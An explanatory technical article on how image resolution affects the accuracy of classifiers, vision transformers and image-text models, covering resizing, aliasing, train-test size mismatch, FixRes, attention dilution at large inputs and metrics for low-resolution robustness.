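# How image resolution affects the reliability of vision models, and how to measure failure on very large images

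## What resolution means and why image models are tested at one size

The resolution of a digital image is the number of pixels in it, usually written as width by height. Each pixel is a coloured dot, stored as three numbers for red, green and blue. A vision model is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes in those numbers and returns information about the image. A classifier returns a label such as "goldfish". An object detector draws boxes around objects such as cars or people, and a multimodal language model, which accepts images and text, can answer a question about the image in words.

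Few of these models work on the file as the camera saved it. Other software shrinks, crops or cuts up the image beforehand, so every image has two resolutions that matter. The source resolution is the width and height of the file before any processing. The received resolution is the width and height of what the model gets. They can be very far apart: an 8K photograph measures 7680 by 4320 pixels, about 33 million in all, while the usual input to an image classifier is 224 by 224, about 50,000. (Researchers have no agreed threshold for "ultra-high resolution". About 4K, or 3840 by 2160 pixels, is a reasonable place to start it.)

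Resolution robustness is the degree to which a model's answers stay correct when only the resolution of the input changes. Changing only the resolution is difficult because resizing a picture usually changes several things at once, and it is rarely obvious which of them caused the model's errors.

### From file to prediction

The routine for ResNet-50, a convolutional network that remains a common reference point, shows the usual steps. Software decodes the compressed file, such as a JPEG, into a grid of numbers. It then resizes the image to 232 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224, according to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks. The code rescales the numbers to run from 0 to 1, subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel and divides by a fixed standard deviation. The network then processes the result and outputs a score for each of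 1,000 categories.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, a newer design that first cuts the image it receives into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. These patches, called visual tokens, play the role that words play in a language model. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide, cut into patches P pixels on a side, gives N = HW/P² tokens. With 16-pixel patches, a 224-pixel square image gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens.

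A multimodal model processes an image in more stages. *Can't Find Waldo* (Schild and de Melo, 2026) lists them in order: preprocessing produces the pixels, tokenization produces the patches, a vision encoder turns the patches into visual features, a projection converts those features into a form the language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer. No later stage can recover detail that preprocessing discards, so a wrong answer may have nothing to do with the model's ability to recognise or reason.

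### Four things that change together

"The same image at a lower resolution" can mean an image with less detail, a smaller object, fewer pixels, or flaws introduced by resizing.

Detail is the information an image holds about the scene, such as the texture of a feather or the strokes of a letter. Apparent object size is the number of pixels an object covers in the image the model receives. The number of pixels or tokens is how much input the model has to process, including any blank background. Resampling artefacts are marks that the resizing rule leaves in the image. Different operations change different combinations of these four properties.

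| Operation | Detail | Apparent object size | Pixels or tokens | Resampling artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink to half the width and height | Falls | Halves | Fall to a quarter | Possible |
| Enlarge to twice the width and height | No gain | Doubles | Rise fourfold | Possible |
| Shrink, then enlarge back | Falls | Same | Same | Possible, from both steps |
| Add a blank border | Same | Same | Rise | None |
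| Crop without resizing | Same inside the crop | Same | Fall | None |

The table assumes that the model accepts the resulting image as it is. If the added border pushes the image over an input limit, the software shrinks the whole image, which also reduces detail and object size.

A field system for identifying birds of prey shows why the distinction matters in practice. The classifier in *Lightweight Image Classification of Raptor Species for Edge Devices* (2026) always receives 224 by 224 pixels, cut from the view of a camera that pans, tilts and zooms. A distant bird may cover only a few dozen pixels before the software stretches it to that size, so the detail in the input varies with zoom and distance even though the pixel count is fixed. The test imitated this by shrinking 1,882 pictures to 32, 64 or 128 pixels and then enlarging them to 224. This isolates the loss of detail fairly well,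 but it leaves out the air turbulence, motion blur and video compression of real long-range footage. The scores are therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of performance in the field.

Schild and de Melo add pixels without adding detail. In one condition they enlarge an image by interpolation, and in another they place the unaltered original on a larger white canvas. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of stretching the content from the effect of giving the model more tokens. The canvas also shifts the image relative to the patch grid. A shift of a few pixels can put a patch boundary through a letter that was previously inside one patch, so the encoder can receive the same content divided differently.

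### Resampling, interpolation and aliasing

Resampling means computing a new pixel grid from an old one. The new grid's points rarely fall exactly on old pixels, so the software has to estimate the values in between. This is called interpolation. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest old pixel. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four old pixels around the point, and bicubic interpolation uses sixteen, with weights that follow a smooth curve.

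Shrinking an image can also distort fine patterns. For example, a row of one-pixel stripes may alternate between black and white. Keeping every second pixel, starting with a black one, halves the width and turns the stripes into a solid black bar. Starting one pixel later produces a solid white bar. Keeping every third pixel still produces alternating black and white pixels, but each one stands for three old pixels, so the picture shows stripes three times as wide as the real ones.

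Those wide stripes are aliasing, false patterns that appear when software shrinks an image without first removing detail too fine for the new grid. A full black-and-white cycle needs at least two pixels, but a half-width grid has only one for each cycle of the original stripes, so no method can keep them. A good method averages neighbouring pixels before it samples, which turns the stripes an even grey, as they look to a person standing far enough away.

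The more an image is shrunk, the more averaging it needs. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021), a study of how researchers score image generators, explains that a smaller output can hold less fine detail, so the smoothing filter must widen to match. Some common resizing functions don't widen it. In the study's example of a 1024-pixel portrait reduced to 299 pixels, the bilinear functions in two popular libraries left hair and glasses visibly noisier than the bicubic function in a third. Readers therefore can't tell exactly what image a model received from the word "bilinear" in a paper's methods section.

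### Why the input size stays fixed

Image models are tested at one size partly because graphics processors run fastest on batches of images. The software stacks each batch into a single block of numbers, so every image in it must have the same height and width. In *Patch n' Pack*, Dehghani, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) trace the habit of resizing or padding every image to this requirement and to limits in older network designs.

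Early image classifiers needed a fixed input size because they ended in fully connected layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, so it works at any size, and a larger image produces a larger grid of responses. A fully connected layer has one weight for every incoming number, so it needs exactly the same count each time. *Spatial Pyramid Pooling in Deep Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a 224-pixel input leaves a 13 by 13 grid after the last convolutional layer and a 180-pixel input leaves a 10 by 10 grid. The paper's solution was to divide the grid, whatever its size, into a fixed number of regions and keep the strongest response from each. It called the fixed input size "artificial", which is correct for convolutional networks. PyTorch lists the minimum input for ResNet-50 as one pixel by one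 pixel, although the network can't be expected to produce a sensible label at that size.

Transformers brought the constraint back in a different form. A transformer has no built-in information about where a patch came from, so the Vision Transformer adds a learned position code to each one. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) describes the difficulty this creates, which is that the model learns one code for each patch, and a larger image has more patches than codes. At 384 pixels the grid is 24 by 24, or 576 patches, but training at 224 pixels produces only 196 codes. Dosovitskiy and colleagues noted that the old codes "may no longer be meaningful" at a higher resolution, so they interpolated the grid of codes to fit. This lets the model run at the new size, but how well it performs without further training has to be measured.

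Larger images also take more computation. Doubling the side of a square image gives four times as many tokens, and because every token in a transformer's attention step compares itself with every other, the number of comparisons grows sixteenfold. *Upsampling DINOv2 features for unsupervised vision tasks and weakly supervised materials segmentation* (2024) describes this as quartic scaling, meaning growth with the fourth power of the side length. This somewhat overstates the growth for the model as a whole, because computation in the other layers rises only in proportion to the number of tokens. Dehghani and colleagues showed that attention also takes up a shrinking share of the total as models get wider, because the other layers grow faster. Even so, the same amount of computation can train a model on many more small images than large ones, which is why 224 became attractive in the first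 place.

The last reason for testing at one size is that it makes networks easier to compare. ImageNet, the standard test for classifiers since the early 2010s, contains labelled photographs of many sizes. Kaiming He and colleagues followed earlier work in resizing the shorter side to 256 pixels, then cropping to 224 by 224. PyTorch still lists accuracy for its older models under that routine, including 56.5% for AlexNet (2012) and 71.6% for the later VGG-16. If each had its own input size, a reader could not tell how much of the gap came from the network and how much from the extra pixels.

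This convention has exceptions. In the same table, the input size for EfficientNet models depends on the variant, and the newer ResNet-50 settings resize to 232 instead of 256. PyTorch says of preprocessing in general that "there is no standard way to do this", because the right method depends on how each model was trained, and that the wrong choice can lower accuracy. A published score therefore applies to a network tested with one particular resizing method.

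### What a fixed size costs a large photograph

Resizing does only modest harm on ImageNet, because most of its photographs have one large subject. *An Analysis of Scale Invariance in Object Detection* (Singh and Davis, 2017) reports a median object size, relative to the image, of 0.554 in ImageNet and 0.106 in COCO, a standard collection for object detection. In an image 224 pixels wide, these medians correspond to objects about 124 and 24 pixels across.

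Resizing does much more damage to a large photograph with a small subject. A car seen from a drone might be 40 pixels wide in a 7680 × 4320 image. Cutting the image's width to 224 pixels divides every length by about 34, which leaves the car roughly 1.2 pixels wide, a dot of slightly different colour. The standard ImageNet routine shrinks the shorter side from 4320 to 256 pixels, which leaves the car about 2.4 pixels wide, but the central crop then discards more than half of the photograph's area, and the car may well be in the discarded part.

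Engineers have three main ways around this, and many systems mix them.

Shrinking the image is the simplest approach. The early multimodal models resized every image to one low resolution, and many current services still shrink images, though to a higher limit. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a 20-pixel car in a drone photograph of 8000 by 6000 pixels, which is about 6 pixels wide when it reaches Anthropic's Claude models.

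Tiling means cutting a large image into pieces that the model processes separately, often with a shrunken overview of the whole. The 40-pixel car stays 40 pixels wide as long as each tile fits the model's input, but covering a 7680 by 4320 photograph at full detail takes 700 224-pixel tiles. Practical systems use fewer, larger tiles. Vohra and Xu cut each photograph into four or nine tiles and let neighbouring tiles overlap by a tenth, which helps when an object straddles a border. An object wider than the overlap can still be split between tiles.

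Native-resolution processing drops the fixed size and lets the number of tokens vary with the size of the image. Dehghani and colleagues, who called the usual fixed resizing "ubiquitous and demonstrably suboptimal", built NaViT, which packs patches from several images of different shapes into one sequence, much as language models pack short texts together. This keeps the batches uniform in shape, which suits the hardware. With 16-pixel patches, an 8K photograph would need 129,600 tokens, more than 660 times the number for a 224-pixel image, and working systems set a ceiling well below that. The host of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that Vohra and Xu tested, does not resize images of up to 16,384 tokens of 32 by 32 pixels each, or about 17 million pixels. An 8K photograph exceeds that limit and is reduced to 5440 by 3072. The 40-pixel car is then about 28 pixels wide, much wider than 1.2 pixels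 but still smaller than in the source image.

### Is resolution a neglected part of robustness?

Several recent papers claim that the effect of resolution on vision models is understudied. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2025) built images that change their apparent subject when they shrink, and wrote in *Resolution Attack* that robustness across resolutions "remains underexplored". Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested multimodal models on the same pictures at twelve sizes, and in *Res-Bench* called the effect of resolution a "critical, under-explored area". Both papers offer a remedy for the gap they describe, so their claims about it deserve some skepticism.

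The claim is too strong for computer vision in general. People who build object detectors have worried about scale for years, since a single street photograph can contain one bus in the foreground and another on the horizon. Singh and Davis showed in 2017 that convolutional networks handle changes in scale badly, and they cite many earlier attempts to fix the problem. Kirupakaran (2026), in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, calls the sensitivity of recognition models to image scale "well established" and cites work going back to 1994, along with a 2021 study that varied input resolution, training data and model size.

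Much of the detection work, however, aimed to raise scores. *Scale Normalized Image Pyramids with AutoFocus for Object Detection* (2021) reports a gain of 1.4% from running a detector on several sizes of each image instead of one. That gain does not measure how often the answer for a given photograph would change if it were resized to half its width.

The standard robustness suites do not test a large change in source resolution with the scene held constant. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced two test sets, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet pictures at five levels of severity. Only pixelation, the effect of enlarging a low-resolution image, concerns resolution directly, though four kinds of blur also remove fine detail. None of them changes the number of pixels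 the model receives, and the headline figure averages all 15 kinds of damage, so pixelation makes up a fifteenth of it. ImageNet-P counts how often a prediction changes along a sequence of slightly altered frames, and gradual rescaling is one of its ten alterations.

Benchmarks for multimodal models include large pictures, but Schild and de Melo observe that they generally show each picture at a single resolution. If a model scores lower on the large pictures than on the small ones, the cause may be the resolution, or the large pictures may come with harder questions. Telling these apart requires testing the same picture and question at more than one size.

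## Classifiers trained at one size and tested at another

A ResNet-50 trained on 224-pixel images labels photographs more accurately when it receives them at 288 pixels. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues measured this on ImageNet in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019). With no change to the network, top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose highest-scoring label is correct, rose from 77.0% to 78.4%. Models usually do best on inputs that resemble their training images, and according to the paper, the 288-pixel images resembled them more closely in apparent object size, despite the different pixel count.

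### How cropping changes the size of objects

Each time the software loads a photograph for training, it picks a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the area and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels, which gives the network more varied examples. At test time, the software always resizes the photograph to 256 pixels (224/0.875) and crops the center to 224, as usual.

Training and testing both produce images 224 pixels on a side, but they magnify the photograph by different amounts. For example, a square photograph might be 1,000 pixels on a side and contain a dog 400 pixels wide. The test routine shrinks the photograph's side to 256 pixels, which makes the dog 102 pixels wide. A square training crop covering half the area is 707 pixels on a side, and shrinking it to 224 makes the dog 127 pixels wide. The dog is larger in training than in testing when the crop covers less than about 77% of the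 photograph (0.875 squared), which is the case for roughly three crops in four.

To get the average, let σ be the side of the training crop as a fraction of the photograph's side. Then, for square photographs and square crops,

object size in testing / object size in training = σ × 256/224.

The software draws the area σ² evenly between 0.08 and 1, so σ runs from 0.28 to 1. Its average is

(2/3) × (1 − 0.28³) / (1 − 0.28²) ≈ 0.71.

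Multiplying by 256/224 gives about 0.81; Touvron and colleagues report 0.80. An object in a test image is therefore about four fifths as large as it appears in training on average, and about a third as large in the extreme case.

The obvious correction is to enlarge test images by a factor of 1/0.80 = 1.25, from 224 pixels to 280. Of the sizes tested in the experiment, 288 pixels was the closest to 280 and performed best. The crop has to grow with the photograph, because enlarging the photograph inside a 224-pixel crop would cut off the edges of a well-framed subject.

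### What a new input size does to the last layers

A larger input also changes the values that reach the network's final layer. ResNet-50's last convolutional layer outputs a grid of responses in each of 2,048 channels. A pooling layer averages each grid into one number, and the final layer classifies the image from the 2,048 averages. At 224 pixels the grid is 7 by 7, so each average summarises 49 responses. At 64 pixels the grid is 2 by 2, and at 448 it is 14 by 14.

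An average of four values, as at 64 pixels, varies more than an average of 49, as at 224. Touvron and colleagues found that shrinking the test image from 224 to 64 pixels raised the share of averages that were exactly zero from 0.5% to 29.8%, and the share above 2 from 1.2% to 11.9%. Enlarging it to 448 pixels produced fewer zeros and a narrower spread. The classifier learned its weights on the 224-pixel distribution, so either change gives it unfamiliar input. Enlarging the test image helps by correcting object size, but it also disturbs the averages, and beyond some size it does more harm than good.

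The table shows where that happened for ResNet-50 networks trained at five sizes. The figures are top-1 accuracy in per cent, with the best in each row in bold.

| Training size | Tested at 64 | Tested at 128 | Tested at 224 | Tested at 288 | Tested at 384 | Tested at 448 | Tested at 480 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63.2 | **68.2** | 55.3 | 42.4 | 23.8 | 13.0 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 48.3 | 73.3 | **75.7** | 73.8 | 69.6 | 65.8 | 63.9 |
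| 160 | 40.1 | 71.2 | **77.3** | 76.6 | 73.8 | 71.5 | 70.2 |
| 224 | 29.4 | 65.4 | 77.0 | **78.4** | 77.7 | 76.6 | 75.9 |
| 384 | 12.6 | 48.0 | 70.5 | 75.2 | 78.2 | **78.8** | 78.7 |

The best test size is larger than the training size in every row. When both are tested at 224 pixels, a network trained at 160 pixels beats one trained at 224, but only by 0.3 points.

Object size probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The networks trained at 64 and 128 pixels are most accurate at 2 and 1.75 times their training size, well above the predicted 1.25, and at those sizes a larger image also holds detail that the smaller one lacks. As a control, Touvron and colleagues retrained with crops of a fixed size, which removes the random enlargement. The 224-pixel network still gained 0.6 points when tested at 256, compared with 1.0 under the usual training. At 384 it lost 2.9 points, whereas the normally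 trained network gained 0.7. Random cropping therefore explains most of the advantage of larger test images, but not all of it.

Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021) showed in *Size Matters* that image size affects accuracy even when a network is trained and tested at the same size and enlarging the images adds no detail. They enlarged the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, a small classification dataset, and trained a separate ResNet-18 at each size. Accuracy was 84.6% at 32 pixels, 92.8% at 224 and 86.8% at 1,024. When they instead placed the original images on a black 160-pixel canvas, the network's layers worked much as they did at 32 pixels, which suggests that the size of the object matters more than the size of the whole image.

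### Fine-tuning at the test size

The 2019 paper's remedy, known as FixRes, is to choose a larger test size and then fine-tune the network by briefly training it on images prepared the way test images are. Fine-tuning changes only the final classifier and the last batch normalisation layer, which rescales each channel using averages and variances recorded in training. For the network trained at 224 pixels, this raised accuracy at 384 from 77.7% to 79.0% and moved the best test size from 288 to 384. Fine-tuning the classifier alone produced nearly all of the gain, reaching 78.9%.

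FixRes also reduced training time. Training at 224 and fine-tuning for 384 took 151.5 hours on one graphics processor, while training at 384 throughout took 348.5 hours and reached only 78.2% accuracy. Using a formula to map the pooled averages back to their old distribution, without further training, did not improve accuracy.

Fine-tuning works less well when the test images are smaller than the training images. On 64-pixel images, it raised the score of the network trained at 224 pixels from 29.4% to 41.7%, but a network trained at 64 pixels scores 63.2%. The small images contain enough detail for the higher score, but adjusting the last layers was not enough to use it.

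In a sequel also titled *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2020) applied the method to EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks whose larger members train on larger images. The method helps small networks trained on small images most. The accuracy of the smallest network, B0, rose from 77.6% to 79.3% when its test size increased from 224 to 320 pixels. The accuracy of B7, trained at 600 pixels, rose from 85.2% to 85.3%, which is no more than the variation between two runs of the same training. On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set that guards against tuning to the old one, B0 gained 2.3 percentage points, while B7 lost 0.3 and B8 lost 0.2.

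### One network for several sizes

FixRes prepares a network for one new size. A phone or robot may need to switch sizes while running, since smaller images take less computation. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition*, trained one network at five sizes from 96 to 224 pixels. All five sizes share the convolutional weights and the classifier, but each has its own batch normalisation because activation statistics differ between sizes. During training, they resized each crop to all five sizes and trained the network at each size to match a weighted average of the five predictions.

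| ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | 224 | 192 | 160 | 128 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 224 only | 77.1 | 75.5 | 72.4 | 66.8 | 54.9 |
| Separate network for each size | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 73.5 | 70.7 |
| One switchable network | 79.3 | 78.8 | 77.9 | 76.3 | 72.7 |

At 96 pixels, the ordinary network is 15.8 points less accurate than one trained at that size. Most of its decline from 77.1% therefore comes from the mismatch between training and test sizes, and the rest from lost detail and smaller input. The switchable network avoids this mismatch and is more accurate than the separate networks at every size. For sizes it was not trained on, Wang and colleagues interpolate between the two nearest sets of batch normalisation values. In their tests on ResNet-18, accuracy stayed high at these intermediate sizes.

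A model can be accurate at every size and still classify the same image differently at different sizes. Wang and colleagues also counted individual images for the switchable ResNet-18. It got 11.4% of them right at 192 pixels but wrong at 96, and 3.4% right at 96 but wrong at 192. Average accuracy changed by about 8 points, while nearly 15% of the images switched between right and wrong. Assessing resolution robustness requires the share of images that switched, but most papers on this subject report only the change in average accuracy.

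### Vision transformers away from their training size

Many vision transformers train with the same kind of random crop, so they have the same object-size mismatch. Many still interpolate their learned position codes to fit a larger image. Newer models often use rotary positions, which use each patch's coordinates to calculate how far to rotate the vectors that attention compares. This method doesn't rely on a fixed list of codes that a larger image could exceed.

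Bruce (2026), in *Spread Too Thin*, tested eleven public ImageNet classifiers with up to sixteen times as many tokens per image as in training. The table gives top-1 accuracy for six of them at each image size, with the images resized from the original photographs. All six were trained at 224 pixels and use learned position codes.

| Model | 224 | 320 | 448 | 640 | 896 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
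| DeiT-S | 79.9 | 79.6 | 75.8 | 64.0 | 41.2 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 82.0 | 79.8 | 74.3 | 63.3 |
| DeiT III-B | 83.8 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 76.1 | 67.0 |
| AugReg ViT-S | 81.4 | 81.7 | 79.0 | 70.7 | 54.5 |
| AugReg2 ViT-B | 85.1 | 85.2 | 82.7 | 73.2 | 53.4 |
| AugReg ViT-L | 85.8 | 86.0 | 84.5 | 80.7 | 74.6 |

A slightly larger test image still improves accuracy, but now by a few tenths of a point at best. At 448 pixels these models lose between 1.3 and 4.1 points, compared with 0.4 for the ResNet-50 of 2019. Accuracy at the training size is also a poor guide to accuracy at other sizes. AugReg2 ViT-B falls from second of the six models at its training size to second from last.

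Some evidence suggests that position codes contribute to the problem. In *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026), a DeiT variant without position codes was slightly less accurate than the standard model at 224 pixels but more accurate at larger sizes. The variant also used a new rule for weakening attention between distant patches, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the codes. Rotary positions did not solve the problem in Bruce's tests. When the software enlarged the 224-pixel crop to 896, a small rotary model's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 24.3%, further than that of DeiT-S, which fell to 31.3%.

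Bruce's own explanation concerns attention. Each token gives every token a score s and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight of patch j = exp(s_j) / (sum of exp(s_k) over all tokens k).

If attention scores stay in the same range while the number of tokens grows, the softmax denominator grows too and every weight shrinks. For example, one important patch might hold half the weight against 196 equally unimportant ones. With sixteen times as many unimportant patches, its share falls to 1/17, or about 6%. Multiplying every score by ln N / ln N₀, where N is the new number of tokens and N₀ the number in training, restores its share to about half.

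This correction needs no training, and at sixteen times the tokens it raised the accuracy of all eleven models on resized photographs by 0.6 to 18.8 points. But it recovered a median of only a third of the loss, and no model returned to its accuracy at the training size. A further test suggests that dilution is a partial cause. Copying each token sixteen times inside the network dilutes attention without changing anything else, and it lowered DeiT-S's accuracy by 6.1 points, compared with 48.0 for enlarging the image. Bruce does not settle why the correction helps beyond countering dilution.

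Only 448 of the 50,000 validation images had enough pixels to supply full detail at a resolution of 896, so the test mostly enlarged smaller pictures. These figures are therefore weaker evidence about large photographs than the pixel counts suggest.

### Encoders trained at several sizes

Current vision encoders, including many inside multimodal models, often train at more than one image size. For those that do, the mismatch has largely disappeared within the range of sizes they trained on. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical recipe. Most of the training uses 256-pixel images and rotary position embeddings, whose coordinates are randomly stretched or squeezed by up to a factor of two so that the model doesn't rely on one spacing. A further 10,000 steps mix large crops of 512 and 768 pixels with small ones of 112 to 336. The paper cites FixRes (2019) for this stage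 but doesn't limit the training to the last layers.

Afterward, accuracy on ImageNet was roughly stable across test sizes. On ObjectNet, a harder set of photographs, accuracy fell slightly at small sizes and rose at large ones. Segmentation, which assigns a label to every pixel, improved with larger images.

Independent figures agree, but they come from classifiers trained separately for each image size. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) reports ImageNet accuracy for the base-size DINOv3 of 83.6%, 84.1%, 84.2% and 84.1% at 256, 384, 512 and 768 pixels. The older DINOv2's accuracy varied almost as little. It peaked at 518 pixels, the largest size in its training, and fell by half a percentage point at 770. Training a new classifier for each size is close to applying part of FixRes every time. The results therefore show that the encoders' features remain useful at each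 size, but not that a classifier trained at 256 pixels would still work at 768.

*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) compared a single flexible model with separate models trained for particular token counts. At 256 tokens, the flexible base-size model scored 78.5% on ImageNet and the dedicated one scored 79.1%, so flexibility lowered accuracy by about half a point. The flexible model reached 80.1% at 676 tokens.

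Another approach is to train one set of weights to work across patch sizes, as in FlexiViT, which Hu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*. A 448-pixel image in 32-pixel patches gives 196 tokens, as many as a 224-pixel image in 16-pixel patches. The image can therefore grow without spreading attention over more tokens, but each token then represents four times as many pixels. Hu and colleagues also point out that token grids change by whole rows or columns, so a small resize can alter the number of tokens as well as the pixels.

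The evidence is thinner for image sizes outside the training range. *What DINO saw* (2026) found that DINOv2 and DINOv3 features generalised well to larger images, and that comparison models trained at one scale failed to keep regions such as an animal's head and body distinct as the size changed. These findings come from inspecting coloured maps of the features, without an accuracy score.

Bruce measured dilution in DINOv2 using registers, which are extra tokens that belong to no patch and serve as working space. Dilution should reduce the share of attention they receive. That share barely changed between 224 and 336 pixels, inside the training range, but above 518 pixels it fell several times faster for the same proportional increase in tokens. Training at several sizes seems to have moved the problem to larger images without removing it.

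Siméoni and colleagues report stable feature maps above 4K, far beyond the 768-pixel training limit, but this too is a visual observation. The largest input in any of the accuracy tests above was 1,024 pixels on a side.

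## Recognition from very small images

A face in security footage or a distant bird may cover only a few dozen pixels, and enlarging the image can't restore the missing detail. In *LR0.FM*, Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025) measured how much less accurate low resolution makes image-text models, which learn from pictures paired with captions. They tested ten families of these models on 15 datasets, using 66 backbones (trained versions of the image encoder).

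Image-text models can classify pictures into categories they weren't trained on, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The image encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for one or more phrases per label, such as "a photo of a goldfish". The model chooses the label whose numbers best match the picture's.

Pathak and colleagues made the test images by shrinking each picture to 128, 64, 32 or 16 pixels on a side and then enlarging it to the model's usual input size, between 224 and 512 pixels. This avoids most of the train-test mismatch described above, although very blurred pictures still differ from the sharp ones used in training.

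An image of 16 by 16 pixels has 256 pixels, about half a per cent of the number in a 224-pixel image. After enlargement to 224, each 16-pixel patch covers about 1.3 of the original pixels, so a visual token represents little more than one blurred dot of colour.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the 15 datasets for three models of similar size.

| Average accuracy (%) | 224 | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 |
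|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-CLIP | 69.6 | 68.8 | 65.2 | 53.5 | 28.1 |
| MetaCLIP | 69.4 | 68.5 | 62.9 | 47.0 | 23.4 |
| OpenCLIP | 70.4 | 68.3 | 63.6 | 49.8 | 24.8 |

Shrinking images to 128 pixels lowers these models' accuracy by about one or two points, and shrinking them to 64 lowers it by four to seven. Most of the loss occurs below 64 pixels. Some of the errors are near misses, such as confusing a vulture with a bald eagle or a bubble with a balloon. Pathak and colleagues also call confusing a church with a volcano reasonable, though the two are similar only in outline. They give examples of such errors but don't report how many there were.

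The size at which accuracy falls also depends on the network. Nishikawa (2026), in *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification*, trained classifiers to tell six birds of prey apart and gave them pictures that had been shrunk and then enlarged to 224 pixels. DINOv2-L, a large transformer, stayed within five points of its full-resolution accuracy on pictures shrunk to 48 pixels, while ResNet-50 stayed within that margin only down to 128 pixels.

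### Relative robustness and the problem of guessing

Models start from different accuracies, so the number of points lost is an awkward way to compare them. Pathak and colleagues start from relative robustness, the fraction of accuracy that remains:

relative robustness = 1 − (A_full − A_small) / A_full = A_small / A_full.

Using the averages in the table, EVA-CLIP keeps 28.1/69.6, or about 40%, at 16 pixels.

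This ratio is misleadingly high for a model that was already close to guessing at full resolution. The Aircraft dataset has 100 categories, so random guessing gets 1% right. One version of ALBEF, an older image-text model, scored 2.7% at full resolution and 1% at 16 pixels. Its relative robustness is 1/2.7 = 37%, almost as high as EVA-CLIP's average, although it could barely recognise aircraft at any size.

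The correction multiplies the ratio by a factor that approaches zero when full-resolution accuracy is near chance. Let E be full-resolution accuracy minus chance, with both written as fractions. Then

corrected robustness = relative robustness × (1 − exp(−200E²)).

For the Aircraft example, E = 0.027 − 0.010 = 0.017, and 200E² is about 0.058. The factor is 1 − exp(−0.058), or 0.056, which reduces the score from 37% to about 2%. The factor rises quickly with accuracy, to 0.39 at five points above chance, 0.86 at ten and 0.99 at fifteen. Pathak and colleagues chose the constant 200 as a compromise between 100 and 500.

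The formula accounts for guessing only at full resolution. A model might label half the images in a ten-category dataset correctly at full resolution but only 10%, the rate expected by chance, when the images are shrunk. E is then 0.4 and the factor is almost 1, so the model scores 20% for guessing. Subtracting chance from both accuracies before dividing would give zero, as it would for the Aircraft example, but that ratio is unstable when full-resolution accuracy is barely above chance.

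Weak models that score well above chance also keep their advantage. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026), a later study of object detectors, went back to the uncorrected ratio. FIBER-B's mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, fell from 49.5 to 30.8 on pixelated images, giving a relative robustness of 0.62. A version fine-tuned to find objects from written descriptions fell from 15.5 to 10.9, giving a higher relative robustness of 0.70 although it was much worse at both resolutions. The paper attributes such scores to random predictions that stay random, but 15.5 is well above zero. If chance is taken as zero, the correction would leave the 0.70 almost unchanged.

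Another option is to track only the images that a model labels correctly at full resolution. Pathak and colleagues rejected this in 2025 because tracking every prediction might not be practical for datasets with millions of images. That concern seems too pessimistic, because the test has to run the model on every image anyway, and storing one right-or-wrong mark for each takes little space.

### Combining 15 datasets into one score

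Pathak and colleagues objected that averaging a model's robustness across the datasets, which is the simplest summary, hides datasets on which models behave unusually. They ranked the 66 backbones by average robustness at 16 pixels and compared that ranking with the one on each dataset, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.99 for ImageNet but only 0.26 for EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images.

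Their alternative, Weighted Aggregated Robustness (WAR), gives each dataset d a weight w_d between 0.1 and 1:

WAR = sum of (w_d × corrected robustness on d) / sum of w_d.

An optimisation program searched for the weights that maximise

0.95 × (ImageNet + ImageNet-V2 + DTD) + ImageNet-A + EuroSAT,

where each name stands for the correlation between the final ranking and the ranking on that dataset. DTD contains textures, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong. The weighting raised EuroSAT's correlation from 0.26 to 0.49 and ImageNet-A's from 0.56 to 0.68. The average across all 15 datasets slipped from 0.89 to 0.87.

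The weights probably have bigger drawbacks than the small drop in the average. Pathak and colleagues chose the five datasets in the target by trial, and the other ten affect the weights only indirectly. They fitted the weights to the same 66 backbones that the score then ranks, so a different pool of models could produce different weights. They also fitted the weights at 16 pixels but used them at every size. More basically, closer agreement with EuroSAT's ranking doesn't make the combined ranking more correct. Someone choosing a model for satellite images would do better to look at the EuroSAT result itself.

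The choice of summary metric can change which model ranks higher. At 16 pixels, OpenCLIP beats MetaCLIP on average accuracy and on plain average robustness (33.4 to 32.1), but MetaCLIP leads on WAR (27.2 to 26.5). Pathak and colleagues acknowledge that WAR may not reflect true robustness and is better suited to comparing models, and they also report the plain average.

### Which models cope best

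Larger models were generally more robust at 16 pixels. The ResNet versions of CLIP did worst, while EVA-CLIP, MetaCLIP, CLIPA and OpenCLIP did best. Robustness depended little on how much computation a model used.

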